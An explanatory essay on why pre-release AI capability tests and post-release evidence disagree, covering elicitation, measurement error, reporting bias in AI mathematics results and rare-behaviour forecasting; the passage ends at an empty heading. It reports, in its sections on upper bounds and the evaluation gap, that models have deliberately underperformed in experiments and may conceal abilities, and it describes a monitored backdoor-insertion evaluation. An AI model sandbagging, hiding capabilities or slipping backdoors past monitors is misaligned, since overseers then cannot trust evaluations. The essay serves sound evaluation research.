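# Comparing AI capability evidence from before and after release: selection effects and confounds

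## What is being compared, and what counts as an error?

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities before the model is available to the public. Developers run these tests, and some let outside groups, including government institutes, run more. The tests cover ordinary skills, such as programming and mathematics, and abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that companies and governments rely partly on these results when deciding about a release. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

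Post-release evidence is everything people learn about a model's abilities after its release, whether from a user's anecdote or a controlled study. It often conflicts with results from pre-release tests, and many people conclude that those tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

### Elicitation and the failed test

Testers can rarely try the harmful act itself, so they use substitutes. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual process. Evaluators work out how a model might cause harm, design proxy tasks that require the same skills, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, some action follows, such as holding back the release. If it fails, the developer treats the dangerous ability as probably absent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this last step depends on a usually unstated assumption that if evaluators cannot get the model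 to perform, nobody else will.

Getting a model to perform well takes work, which the field calls elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the main techniques. Testers can write prompts that push the model to break a task into parts, give it access to a command line or the internet, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes the next command. The Institute estimates that such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training.

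*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case in which the effect was large. On CyberSecEval 2, a public set of security problems, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. When Google's Project Naptime put the same model into a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times.

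A failed test therefore shows little more than that this attempt failed. Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. She may only have misunderstood the wording of the question. Similarly, a language model can fail to answer in the required format even though it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Evaluators of AI have adopted the distinction, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) concludes from it that poor performance does not necessarily mean that the competence is missing.

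The argument that pre-release evaluations err on the low side is based on a recurring pattern. Testers report that a model cannot do something, or does it badly, and users later find that it can. Since a verified success is much stronger evidence than a failure, the users are right and the testers were wrong.

Several factors make that conclusion hard to draw. People publicise surprising successes more readily than failures, and far more people are searching after release than before. The model behind a product name may change, and new tools appear. A gain on one task may not recur on another. Testers and users work under different conditions, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Disappointing results have also been recorded. All of these bear on the size or sign of an error, but "error" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies what was being estimated.

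### Capability under stated conditions

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed in 2024 that a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". *Just aware enough* (2026) adopts this definition. "Reliably" excludes lucky successes, and Harding and Sharadin also exclude success by coincidence, as when a model has memorised the answer. Whether a model has a capability then depends mostly on which conditions count as "appropriate", and different people specify these differently.

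The international vocabulary of measurement, maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), defines *reference operating conditions* (entry 4.11) as the conditions that a standard prescribes for judging an instrument or comparing results. For an AI model, these are the model version, the tools, the budget of time and computation, the user's skill and the date. If any of them changes, the capability may change too, even if nobody has made an error.

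Published work often leaves these conditions out. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim that does not state how the tester elicited the performance is a claim about a testing configuration. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of those they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among full articles on reasoning models, which can work through intermediate steps before they answer, 21.2% disclosed whether this reasoning was on. These are academic papers, not developers' release tests, but the same problem arises for anyone comparing an old score with a new success.

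Regulators have begun to specify reference conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes Appendix 3.2 of the European Union's code of practice for AI as requiring elicitation that matches both the capabilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. A model's capability may well differ between these two sets of conditions.

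With the conditions fixed, error has a simple definition. The JCGM's entry *2.16 measurement error* gives it as the measured value minus a reference value. For evaluations:

error = estimate − capability under the reference conditions

A negative error means the estimate was too low. The JCGM notes that an error is not the same as a mistake, so a tester can produce one without doing anything wrong. It also notes that the error is unknown when the reference is a true value that nobody has established. This is nearly always the case with AI models. Post-release evidence is useful because it offers a second look at the reference value, though often under conditions other than those the tester had in mind.

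Some of the error is chance and some is not. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, start from the classical theory of human testing, in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus random error ε that averages out to zero. They argue that AI systems break this assumption, and write the score on item i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here s is the shift from the question's phrasing, r the shift from settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers, and g the shift from context, such as standing instructions to the model. More questions or repetitions shrink the effect of ε but don't correct a bad setting that applies to every question. Under-elicitation is a systematic shift of this sort, in which the result is below what the model could have done under the stated conditions because the tester did too little to draw it out.

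Defining θ also requires choosing how to treat different phrasings of a question. Jo and Wilson's worked examples define capability as an average over the natural phrasings. People who test for danger usually want the result from the best phrasing, because an attacker will look for it. A score that is correct for the average can therefore be too low for the best phrasing.

### Four quantities

Whether a test result looks too high or too low depends on the reference it is compared with, as an invented example shows. A developer tests a model on 100 programs, each with one security flaw, using a simple scaffold and allowing one attempt per program. The model finds 40 flaws. A more patient team, using only the tools available that month, would have found 55 with the same snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model). A year later, someone publishes a better scaffold, and the same snapshot finds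 80. Ordinary programmers using the snapshot through a chat window find 15.

| Quantity | Flaws found per 100 | Error if the developer's 40 stands for it |
|---|---|---|
| What the evaluator measured | 40 | none, apart from chance |
| What the model could have done with the tools of that date | 55 | −15 |
| What it can do with later tools | 80 | −40 |
| What ordinary users achieve | 15 | +25 |

Chance alone would change the measured rate. With 100 programs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a model with a long-run rate of 40% in that set-up could plausibly score anywhere from 30% to 50%.

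The shortfall of 15 is under-elicitation, and a critic could fairly hold it against the developer. The shortfall of 40 is different because 25 of those points came from a scaffold that did not exist at the time. If the developer had offered its score of 40 as a forecast of what customers would get, the forecast was far too high. Two people who cite the 80 and the 15 against the same test can both be factually correct. The GPT-4 Turbo case is ambiguous in the same way. The score rose 66 points, from 5% to 71%, but whether that gap counts as under-elicitation depends on whether the first testers could have built something like Naptime's scaffold themselves.

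### An estimate or an upper bound

The table treats the 40 as a best guess, but some safety testing aims for an upper bound instead. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that yields a number that the model's score on some measure of risk will not exceed in a particular deployment. One example is a model that might plant backdoors (hidden ways in) while it writes a company's code, where the measure of risk is the number of backdoors. Researchers build programming problems in which the model tries to insert backdoors despite monitoring, and a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts it towards the most promising attacks. The researchers then extrapolate conservatively from the results to actual use.

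The red team stands in for users. If it has more skill and labour than the people who might misuse the model, its best result should exceed theirs. Redwood gives the example of 100 full-time contractors compared with lone terrorists. But the comparison holds only while the deployment stays the same. Scaffolds and training methods improve, and no developer can assemble a team that stands in for the entire machine-learning research community. Redwood proposes forecasting the improvements or repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, where the developer can still respond.

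A ceiling is wrong only if a result exceeds it. Suppose the developer adds a margin to its 40 and reports that the model will find at most 60 flaws in 100. The 15 that ordinary users find is no longer an error, since a ceiling should be above typical use, and neither is the 55. The 80 exceeds the ceiling, but it counts against the developer only if the ceiling was meant to cover later tools.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to know when elicitation has reached its limit, and that a model that fails may succeed after further training, with a new scaffold or through a new way of interacting with it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument about models that conceal what they can do. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a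 model that lacks the ability, so its behaviour gives no upper bound unless it cooperates.

Barnett and Thiergart disagree with Redwood less than it seems. They rule out an upper bound on everything a model might ever do, while Redwood's upper bound is relative to particular adversaries and a fixed set of tools. Barnett and Thiergart also accept that for misuse by people, evaluators need only outperform the likely attackers, which they think is feasible in principle but very unlikely in current practice. A developer can therefore defend an upper bound, but only if it states the conditions and has good reason to think the model is not hiding its abilities.

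### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Their evidence, all from before December 2025, shows that tests can either overestimate or underestimate them.

Tests often overstate how useful a model is. Models may have trained on the test questions, multiple-choice formats allow shortcuts, and controlled settings leave out much of what makes real work hard. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent wrote code that functioned but needed a lot of human work on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. In another, experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks.

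For dangerous capabilities, the concern is instead that tests may miss something a system can do. Results depend heavily on the particular examples and prompts, so it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do something. In experiments, models have deliberately underperformed. A red team that finds nothing does not show that the risk is low, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

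These findings do not contradict each other. A score overstates usefulness mostly when compared with what ordinary users achieve, and it misses danger when compared with the most that a capable and determined person could get out of the model. One evaluation can have both errors, as the invented one does. Some of the Report's cases concern how models behave rather than what they are able to do. When researchers trained models to sound warm, the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. This is a gap between testing and use, but it is not evidence that anyone had underestimated the models' abilities.

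### Three claims about the sign

"Evaluations err on the low side" can be a claim about a single verdict, the average verdict, or the verdicts used to decide whether a model is safe to release. Evidence for one of these claims may be no evidence for another.

A developer's conclusion that a model could not do a task under stated conditions is the easiest to refute, because one verified success under those conditions is enough. A success rate is harder to refute, since one success is compatible with a rate of 5% or 40%.

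Calculating an average error requires the whole population of evaluations, including both overestimates and underestimates, with every error measured against the same quantity. Even with fifty well-documented underestimates, evaluations could still overestimate capability on average if nobody collected the overestimates. The same evaluations could also, on average, underestimate what the best use of the tools available at the time could achieve and overestimate what ordinary use achieved.

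Release decisions depend on judgments about capability near a risk threshold, the level at which a developer has committed to add safeguards or hold the model back. If the threshold in the invented example is 50, the developer would release the model on a score of 40 but not on a score of 55, so the 15-point shortfall changes the decision. If the threshold is 90, the same shortfall changes nothing. Evaluations that are accurate on average could still underestimate or overestimate capability near the threshold.

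Even an unbiased pre-release test will seem to underestimate the models that pass it. Suppose a model's capability is exactly 50, the developer restricts or withholds models that score 50 or above, and the test's errors are random. About half the possible results will be underestimates. In those cases the model is released without extra safeguards, and users can discover that it does more than the test found. The other results are overestimates, but they lead the developer to restrict or withhold the model, so users have less opportunity to show that the result was too high.

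Caution, by contrast, pushes verdicts upward. The developers who added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out a danger, which requires less evidence than demonstrating one. If some of those models would not have given a novice any real help, the verdicts on them were too high.

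## Which discoveries made after release become public?

Withholding a model from the public because of a high test score limits the evidence that could show the score was too high. Evidence is also limited after a release, because people choose which of their results to publish. If some kinds of result are more likely to become public than others, the public record misrepresents how often each occurs, which researchers call reporting bias.

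Measuring this selection effect requires knowing how many attempts were made, including failures. For most uses of AI, nobody knows this number. Mathematics is a partial exception. In 2026, AI systems solved many previously unsolved problems, and a few groups also counted the failures. Some of the results came from companies testing unreleased models, so they are not strictly post-release evidence, but the incentives to publish are much the same.

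### Successes without a denominator

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote in a social media post on 17 January that what people hear about AI tools' results on open problems is heavily skewed towards successes. A person or company that tries a tool on an open problem and gets nowhere has little incentive to report it, and the failures that are reported spread less widely than successes.

The post recommended *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a public database of language models' attempts on open problems, including failed ones. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven had started the database. Most of the attempts used GPT-5.2 Pro, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. Many of the problems came from Thomas Bloom's online list of questions that the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised.

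Tao used the database to estimate a success rate of one or two percent on Erdős problems. With more than 600 problems open, that would still mean at least six to twelve solutions. Tao thought this impressive, but noted that the great majority of the solved problems were easy and that the median Erdős problem was still out of reach.

That estimate is now out of date because models have improved greatly. Even in January, it depended on what counted as a success. In *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that the model's output claimed a solution. Reviewers can then label the entry as incorrect, trivial, a copy of a known result, or an answer to the wording of the problem but not its intent. Only the label "accepted" means that someone has verified the solution. Scientific American described a similar ambiguity in the wider tally. AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into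 the "solved" column within a few months, but mostly by finding solutions in the existing literature.

People also choose which problems to try. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao noticed solutions tended to be simpler when an AI did more of the work. This is partly because people can cheaply run autonomous systems on hundreds of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions.

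Companies' announcements were harder to interpret because they often came with no record of failures. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results from an internal version of its next major model, Astra. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour from a mathematics blog that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get its ten solutions, a success rate of 2%. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the rate was at most 1% to 5%.

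Later that month, Tao (2026) complained in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that most of the evidence about AI and mathematics did not come from controlled conditions, and that "successes are announced and failures are not". Companies and users often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost, the amount of human help and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Tao's essay states the general claim about AI as a template in which some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, will accomplish some research tasks at some success rate. People who fill in each "some" differently are making different claims. Most of these blanks are what the previous section called reference conditions.

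### A test that counts the failures

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, the research organisation Epoch AI worked with Bloom on a benchmark that fixes the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

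Each model may try each conjecture once, and the attempt ends if the model has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. It has mathematical software and an offline library of papers, but no internet access or human help. To succeed, it must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then confirms that the model has proved exactly the right statement without adding assumptions.

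A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. The other four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none. The 3% is imprecise because it is based on only two successes, and another list of equally hard problems could well have given zero or four.

The score also depended on the budget. In the same run, Astra disproved a third conjecture, which Erdős first posed in 1931. Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Astra could spend that much only because OpenAI had not yet published its prices and the software tracking the spending assumed lower ones. With a limit of $500, the score would have been at least 4%.

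Epoch AI also ran Astra on the problems again, often with a larger budget per problem. Across all attempts, the model resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. It succeeded in all six attempts on one of the five and all four on another. It resolved the conjecture from 1931 in two of four attempts, and each of the last two in one of three. On 56 of the others, all 172 completed attempts failed. At least with these budgets, Astra could solve a few of the problems quite reliably and most of them hardly ever, so a score of 3% does not mean that it had a 3% chance on each.

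Adamczewski and Bloom warn that the scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI gives an example from earlier in 2026, when an OpenAI model settled the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Erdős problem in geometry. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the ordinary proof could cite.

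Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, up from the original two. The 17 include every solution by a human or an AI, regardless of cost, and many came from an OpenAI model other than Astra. The increase therefore doesn't show that Epoch AI's pre-release evaluation greatly underestimated Astra. The list of problems is still fixed, but the number of attempts behind the 17 is unknown.

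### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI published that model's results on 6 October 2026, and this time it also said how many problems the model had attempted. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release, which contained 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

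The success rate is 9% if all 372 results count. Leech and colleagues report that 63% were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. If only the full solutions count, the rate falls to 6%. At the time of their analysis, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, or about 4% of the problems tried. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change these rates much. All three rates were well below the 45% OpenAI gave in an earlier announcement.

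One of the most important results also provides little evidence about what a model can do with a single prompt. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI said this proof did not come from its standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more computation than the others.

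Another way to get a denominator is to list important problems and count how many get solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than were resolved from 1992 through 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The 32 included the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

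Reporting bias has little effect on a count like this because hardly anyone would keep a proof of the Riemann hypothesis secret for long. The count is good evidence of how much AI has changed mathematics, but it cannot give a success rate per attempt because nobody knows how often people and AI systems have tried and failed to solve the 100 problems.

djbinder also tested the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can settle a question without a general proof. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share in OpenAI's October release was also about a fifth.

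### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

The number of problems attempted is also known for two other projects. For First Proof, mathematicians contributed research problems that they had solved but never posted online. In its second round, the organisers gave ten of these to four AI systems, and expert referees judged the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe a run by Tsoukalas and colleagues, whose proof-searching agent tried all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had by then written in Lean.

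| Project | Problems | Model and budget | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanisvili and Seven's database, January 2026 | Open Erdős problems of all kinds | Mostly GPT-5.2 Pro, no common budget | Judgment based on reviewed entries | 1–2% |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues | 353 statements, including variants and parts of problems | A proof-searching agent | Lean proof or disproof | 9 (3%) |
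| First Proof, second round | 10 problems with unpublished solutions | Four systems available in May 2026, tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | At least one answer that referees passed | 7 (70%) |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 difficult open conjectures | Pre-release GPT-6 Astra, one attempt, $300 | Lean proof or disproof | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 open problems | Unreleased model, usually one prompt | Solution or substantial progress | 372 (9%) |

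In the table, AI scored 70% on First Proof in May and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős in September, mostly because the September problems were harder. Every First Proof problem already had a short proof, while mathematicians had failed for decades to settle the conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. First Proof also gave credit if any one of four systems succeeded, and it accepted proofs in ordinary language.

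The 9% and 3% results also don't show that OpenAI's October model was three times as good as Astra. The 9% came from a different set of problems (4,000 rather than Bloom's 68), includes partial progress, and did not require a Lean proof within $300. The October model may well have been much better, as its solutions to problems on Bloom's list suggest. A fair comparison would give both models the same problems and budget and judge them by the same standard, as FrontierMath Erdős did for its first five models.

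A Lean proof that passes the checker is valid however many other problems the model failed to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that, at a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, each resolution has an expected cost of about $10,000, which they suggest is modest for an important open problem. A low success rate matters much less to someone who can afford many attempts and can tell when one has worked than to someone who wants to know whether the model will solve the next problem.

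### The arithmetic of reporting bias

Public reports can greatly overstate a model's success rate when people report successes more often than failures. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to solve problems with a model, and 10 succeed. If they report 90% of the successes and 1% of the failures, the public sees 9 successes and about 10 failures. About 48% of the reported attempts are successes, compared with 1% of all attempts.

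In general, if p is the true success rate, a the share of successes that people report and b the share of failures that they report, then:

share of successes among reports = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p at 1%, the result changes as follows:

| Successes that people report | Failures that people report | Successes among all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% |
| 90% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 48% |
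| 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 45% | 0.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters, so if everyone becomes half as likely to report anything, as in the fifth row, the public sees fewer reports but the same mixture. Reporting more failures corrects the picture much faster than reporting fewer successes. In the example, raising b from 1% to 10% lowers the share from 48% to 8%.

The same formula shows why nobody can correct the public record from the reports alone. Suppose 48% of the reports about a model are successes. If people are equally likely to report a success or a failure, the true success rate is also 48%. If they are 10 times as likely to report a success as a failure, the true rate is about 8%, and if they are 1,000 times as likely, it is below 0.1%. The reports don't show which ratio is right, so someone has to count the attempts.

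False successes distort the public record further. Suppose that in 5% of the 990 failures, the model produces a wrong proof that its user believes. If users announce 90% of these roughly 50 wrong proofs, 45 false solutions join the 9 real ones, and five out of six announced successes are wrong. Checking the proofs removes this problem, so a verified result deserves far more weight than an announcement. Checking does not reveal the failures that went unreported.

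### Who has a reason to report what

Successes attract customers and investors, so AI companies have a reason to announce them. Tao argues that the industry's financial incentives reward achievements that are easy to demonstrate and quote. A company may also disclose how many problems it tried, as OpenAI did in its October release. However, Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

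An amateur who solves an Erdős problem with a chatbot may get worldwide attention, while one who fails has no result to share. Professional mathematicians also rarely have a reason to write up a failed attempt. Organisations that run benchmarks, by contrast, set out to measure the success rate, so they can publish a score of zero as readily as any other. Critics of AI have some reason to publicise failures, especially embarrassing ones, so the probability that a failure becomes public is not equally low for every kind of failure.

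People who discover dangerous capabilities may have reasons not to publicize them. Someone who uses a model to break into a company's computers has a strong reason to keep quiet. A security researcher who finds that a model can do the same may wait to publish until the company has fixed the flaw. If 10 out of 1,000 attempts at a harmful task succeeded, and each success had a 1% chance of becoming public, probably none would become public. A lack of reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator correctly judged a model unable to help with a harmful task.

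In ordinary use, reporting bias also affects which evaluation errors people learn about. Users discover that a test underestimated a model when they succeed at something with it, and that a test overestimated it when they fail. Suppose that 100 evaluations were too low and 100 too high, that each error was discovered once, and that people reported successes and failures at the same rates as before, 90% and 1%. The public would hear of 90 underestimates and one overestimate. If only 20 evaluations were too low and 180 were too high, the public would still hear of 18 underestimates and about two overestimates. We would therefore expect a long list of abilities that testers missed even if most evaluation errors were overestimates.

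## How much does the number of people searching matter?

Even if people reported every failure, users would still discover abilities that testers had missed, because users make far more attempts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that a company has to release a model to a million people to learn some of what the model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which quotes the remark, gives the example of users discovering that models do much better on some problems if the prompt asks them to reason step by step.

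CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, applies Amodei's remark to ChatGPT, which gained a million users within five days of its release. The article's example is that ChatGPT gave absurd replies, such as the number 128, when people asked it to repeat certain odd strings. This example supports the remark less well, because it is a malfunction rather than an ability and CFG credits two researchers with finding it. Their knowledge of what to look for may have mattered more than how many other people were using ChatGPT.

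A million users make more attempts than a test team, and some of them know better methods. The team may have underestimated the model if users succeed because of a better method, but its measurement may be correct if they succeed only because they try more often.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that every attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, and that the result of one attempt does not affect any other. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

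1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. A small team that makes 2,000 attempts has about a 2% chance of seeing a success. If users make a million attempts with the same model, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99%, and on average ten will.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 2,000 attempts | At least one success in a million attempts | Average successes in a million attempts |
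|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | almost 100% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | over 99.99% | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.2% | 63% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02% | 10% | 0.1 |

The number of people searching matters most for the success rates in the middle of the table. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the team and the users will probably both notice, and if it succeeds once in 10 million, both will probably miss it.

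The team's 2,000 failures still put an upper limit on the true success rate. If the rate were 1 in 670, the chance of 2,000 straight failures would be only about 5%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower. In general, n failures and no successes give an upper limit of about 3/n. CFG describes a test in which a model has a hundred opportunities to lie and never does. By the same rule, the model might still lie in up to 3% of such situations.

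At a success rate of 1 in 670, users would get about 1,500 successes in a million attempts. The team could therefore be right that the model succeeds less than 0.15% of the time, even if users publish a thousand examples of success.

### When attempts differ or fail together

In practice, attempts often fail for a shared reason, which makes a large number of them less informative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has learned a fact that a task requires. If it has, 1 attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and if it hasn't, none do. The average chance per attempt is still 1 in 100,000. The team's chance of a success in 2,000 attempts hardly changes (1.8% instead of 2.0%), but the users' chance in a million attempts falls from over 99.99% to 10%. After 50,000 attempts without a success, the model probably lacks the fact, and further attempts are almost certainly futile.

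Epoch AI's repeated runs on Erdős problems had this pattern. The model solved a couple of the conjectures in every run and most of them in none.

Some shared causes of failure would disappear with a better prompt. Willison (2026) reproduced prompts from Anthropic researchers who had used Claude Mythos to find mathematical flaws in encryption methods. One prompt included the complaint that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". If a thousand users all let the model give up, their attempts reveal little more than one would, whereas a user who insists that it try has a much better chance of success.

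Users' skills differ too. Suppose specialists make 100 of the million attempts and succeed 1 time in 10, while the other 999,900 attempts have no chance of success. The average success rate is again 1 in 100,000, and at least one success is again almost certain. But the large number of users matters here only because it includes the specialists. A test team that hired one specialist to make 20 attempts would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

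Users also try tasks that no evaluator thought of. A team that tests 200 tasks learns little about the thousands it left out, even if it repeats those 200 many times.

A success adds to the public record only if someone recognises it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and users recognise a fraction r of their successes, the chance of at least one recognised success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − rp)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 100,000 and r at 1%, a million attempts produce ten successes on average, but the chance that anyone recognises one is only about 10%. Evaluators usually have an answer key or an automatic check, so they miss far fewer of their successes.

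### Forecasting rare results from a small test

A test team cannot make a million attempts at every task, but it can estimate what would happen if it did. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day.

Jones and colleagues first estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. A model's answers vary by chance, so a query that failed once might still work one time in 1,000. An ordinary test would record it as a failure, just like a query that never works. The researchers can estimate the probability by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour, or, with less compute, by calculating the probability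 that the model gives one particular answer.

As people try more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them is likely to rise. The highest out of 100 queries should be near the 99th percentile of all possible queries, and the highest out of 10,000 near the 99.99th. To forecast the highest out of 10,000 from a test of 100, researchers need to know how quickly elicitation probability rises at the top of the distribution.

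They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that only one query in n exceeds, Q(n), is the one for which S = 1/n. Solving for it gives

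Q(n) ≈ −(log n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore raises the top score by the same amount. This means that −log p, where p is the original probability, shrinks by the same factor each time.

Suppose the best of 100 queries has an elicitation probability, p, of 1 in a million, and the best of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the best of 10,000 queries will work about 1 time in 460, the best of 100,000 about 1 time in 60, and the best of a million about 1 time in 15. Someone with the best query could then fairly easily produce a behaviour that the testers never saw.

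Jones and colleagues find a and b by fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores in the test and ignoring the rest. They compare this tail method with a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, so its forecast for the best queries depends largely on the many mediocre ones.

For the main experiment, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, seeking hazardous chemical or biological information. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the tail method and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. The tail method came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of its forecasts must have missed by far more. Larger tests made the tail method considerably more accurate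 but barely helped the log-normal method.

When extrapolating from the same test results, the tail method underestimated the true maximum in 34% of cases and the log-normal method did so in 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. The tail method was usually too high, and the log-normal method was usually too low. Jones and colleagues worry more about underestimates, because underestimates give developers a false sense of security.

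The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries works when each gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different p for each query. They found that the result can be high even when no single query works often, because many small chances add up.

All of this assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so only the number of queries changed. Real users adjust their prompts when a model refuses, and they try new things as they learn what it can do. If the test contains only novices' queries and the users include specialists, the most extreme test results are of little use for predicting the specialists' results. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while going from a thousand queries to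 billions is more than a millionfold increase.

The main experiment also did not test whether a model could do something difficult. Developers had trained the models to refuse the kind of request it used, so a high elicitation probability mostly meant that a safeguard had failed. Another experiment tested how models chose between two actions in multiple-choice questions. The same arithmetic could apply to hard tasks, but Jones and colleagues did not try it on them.

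### Two open contests

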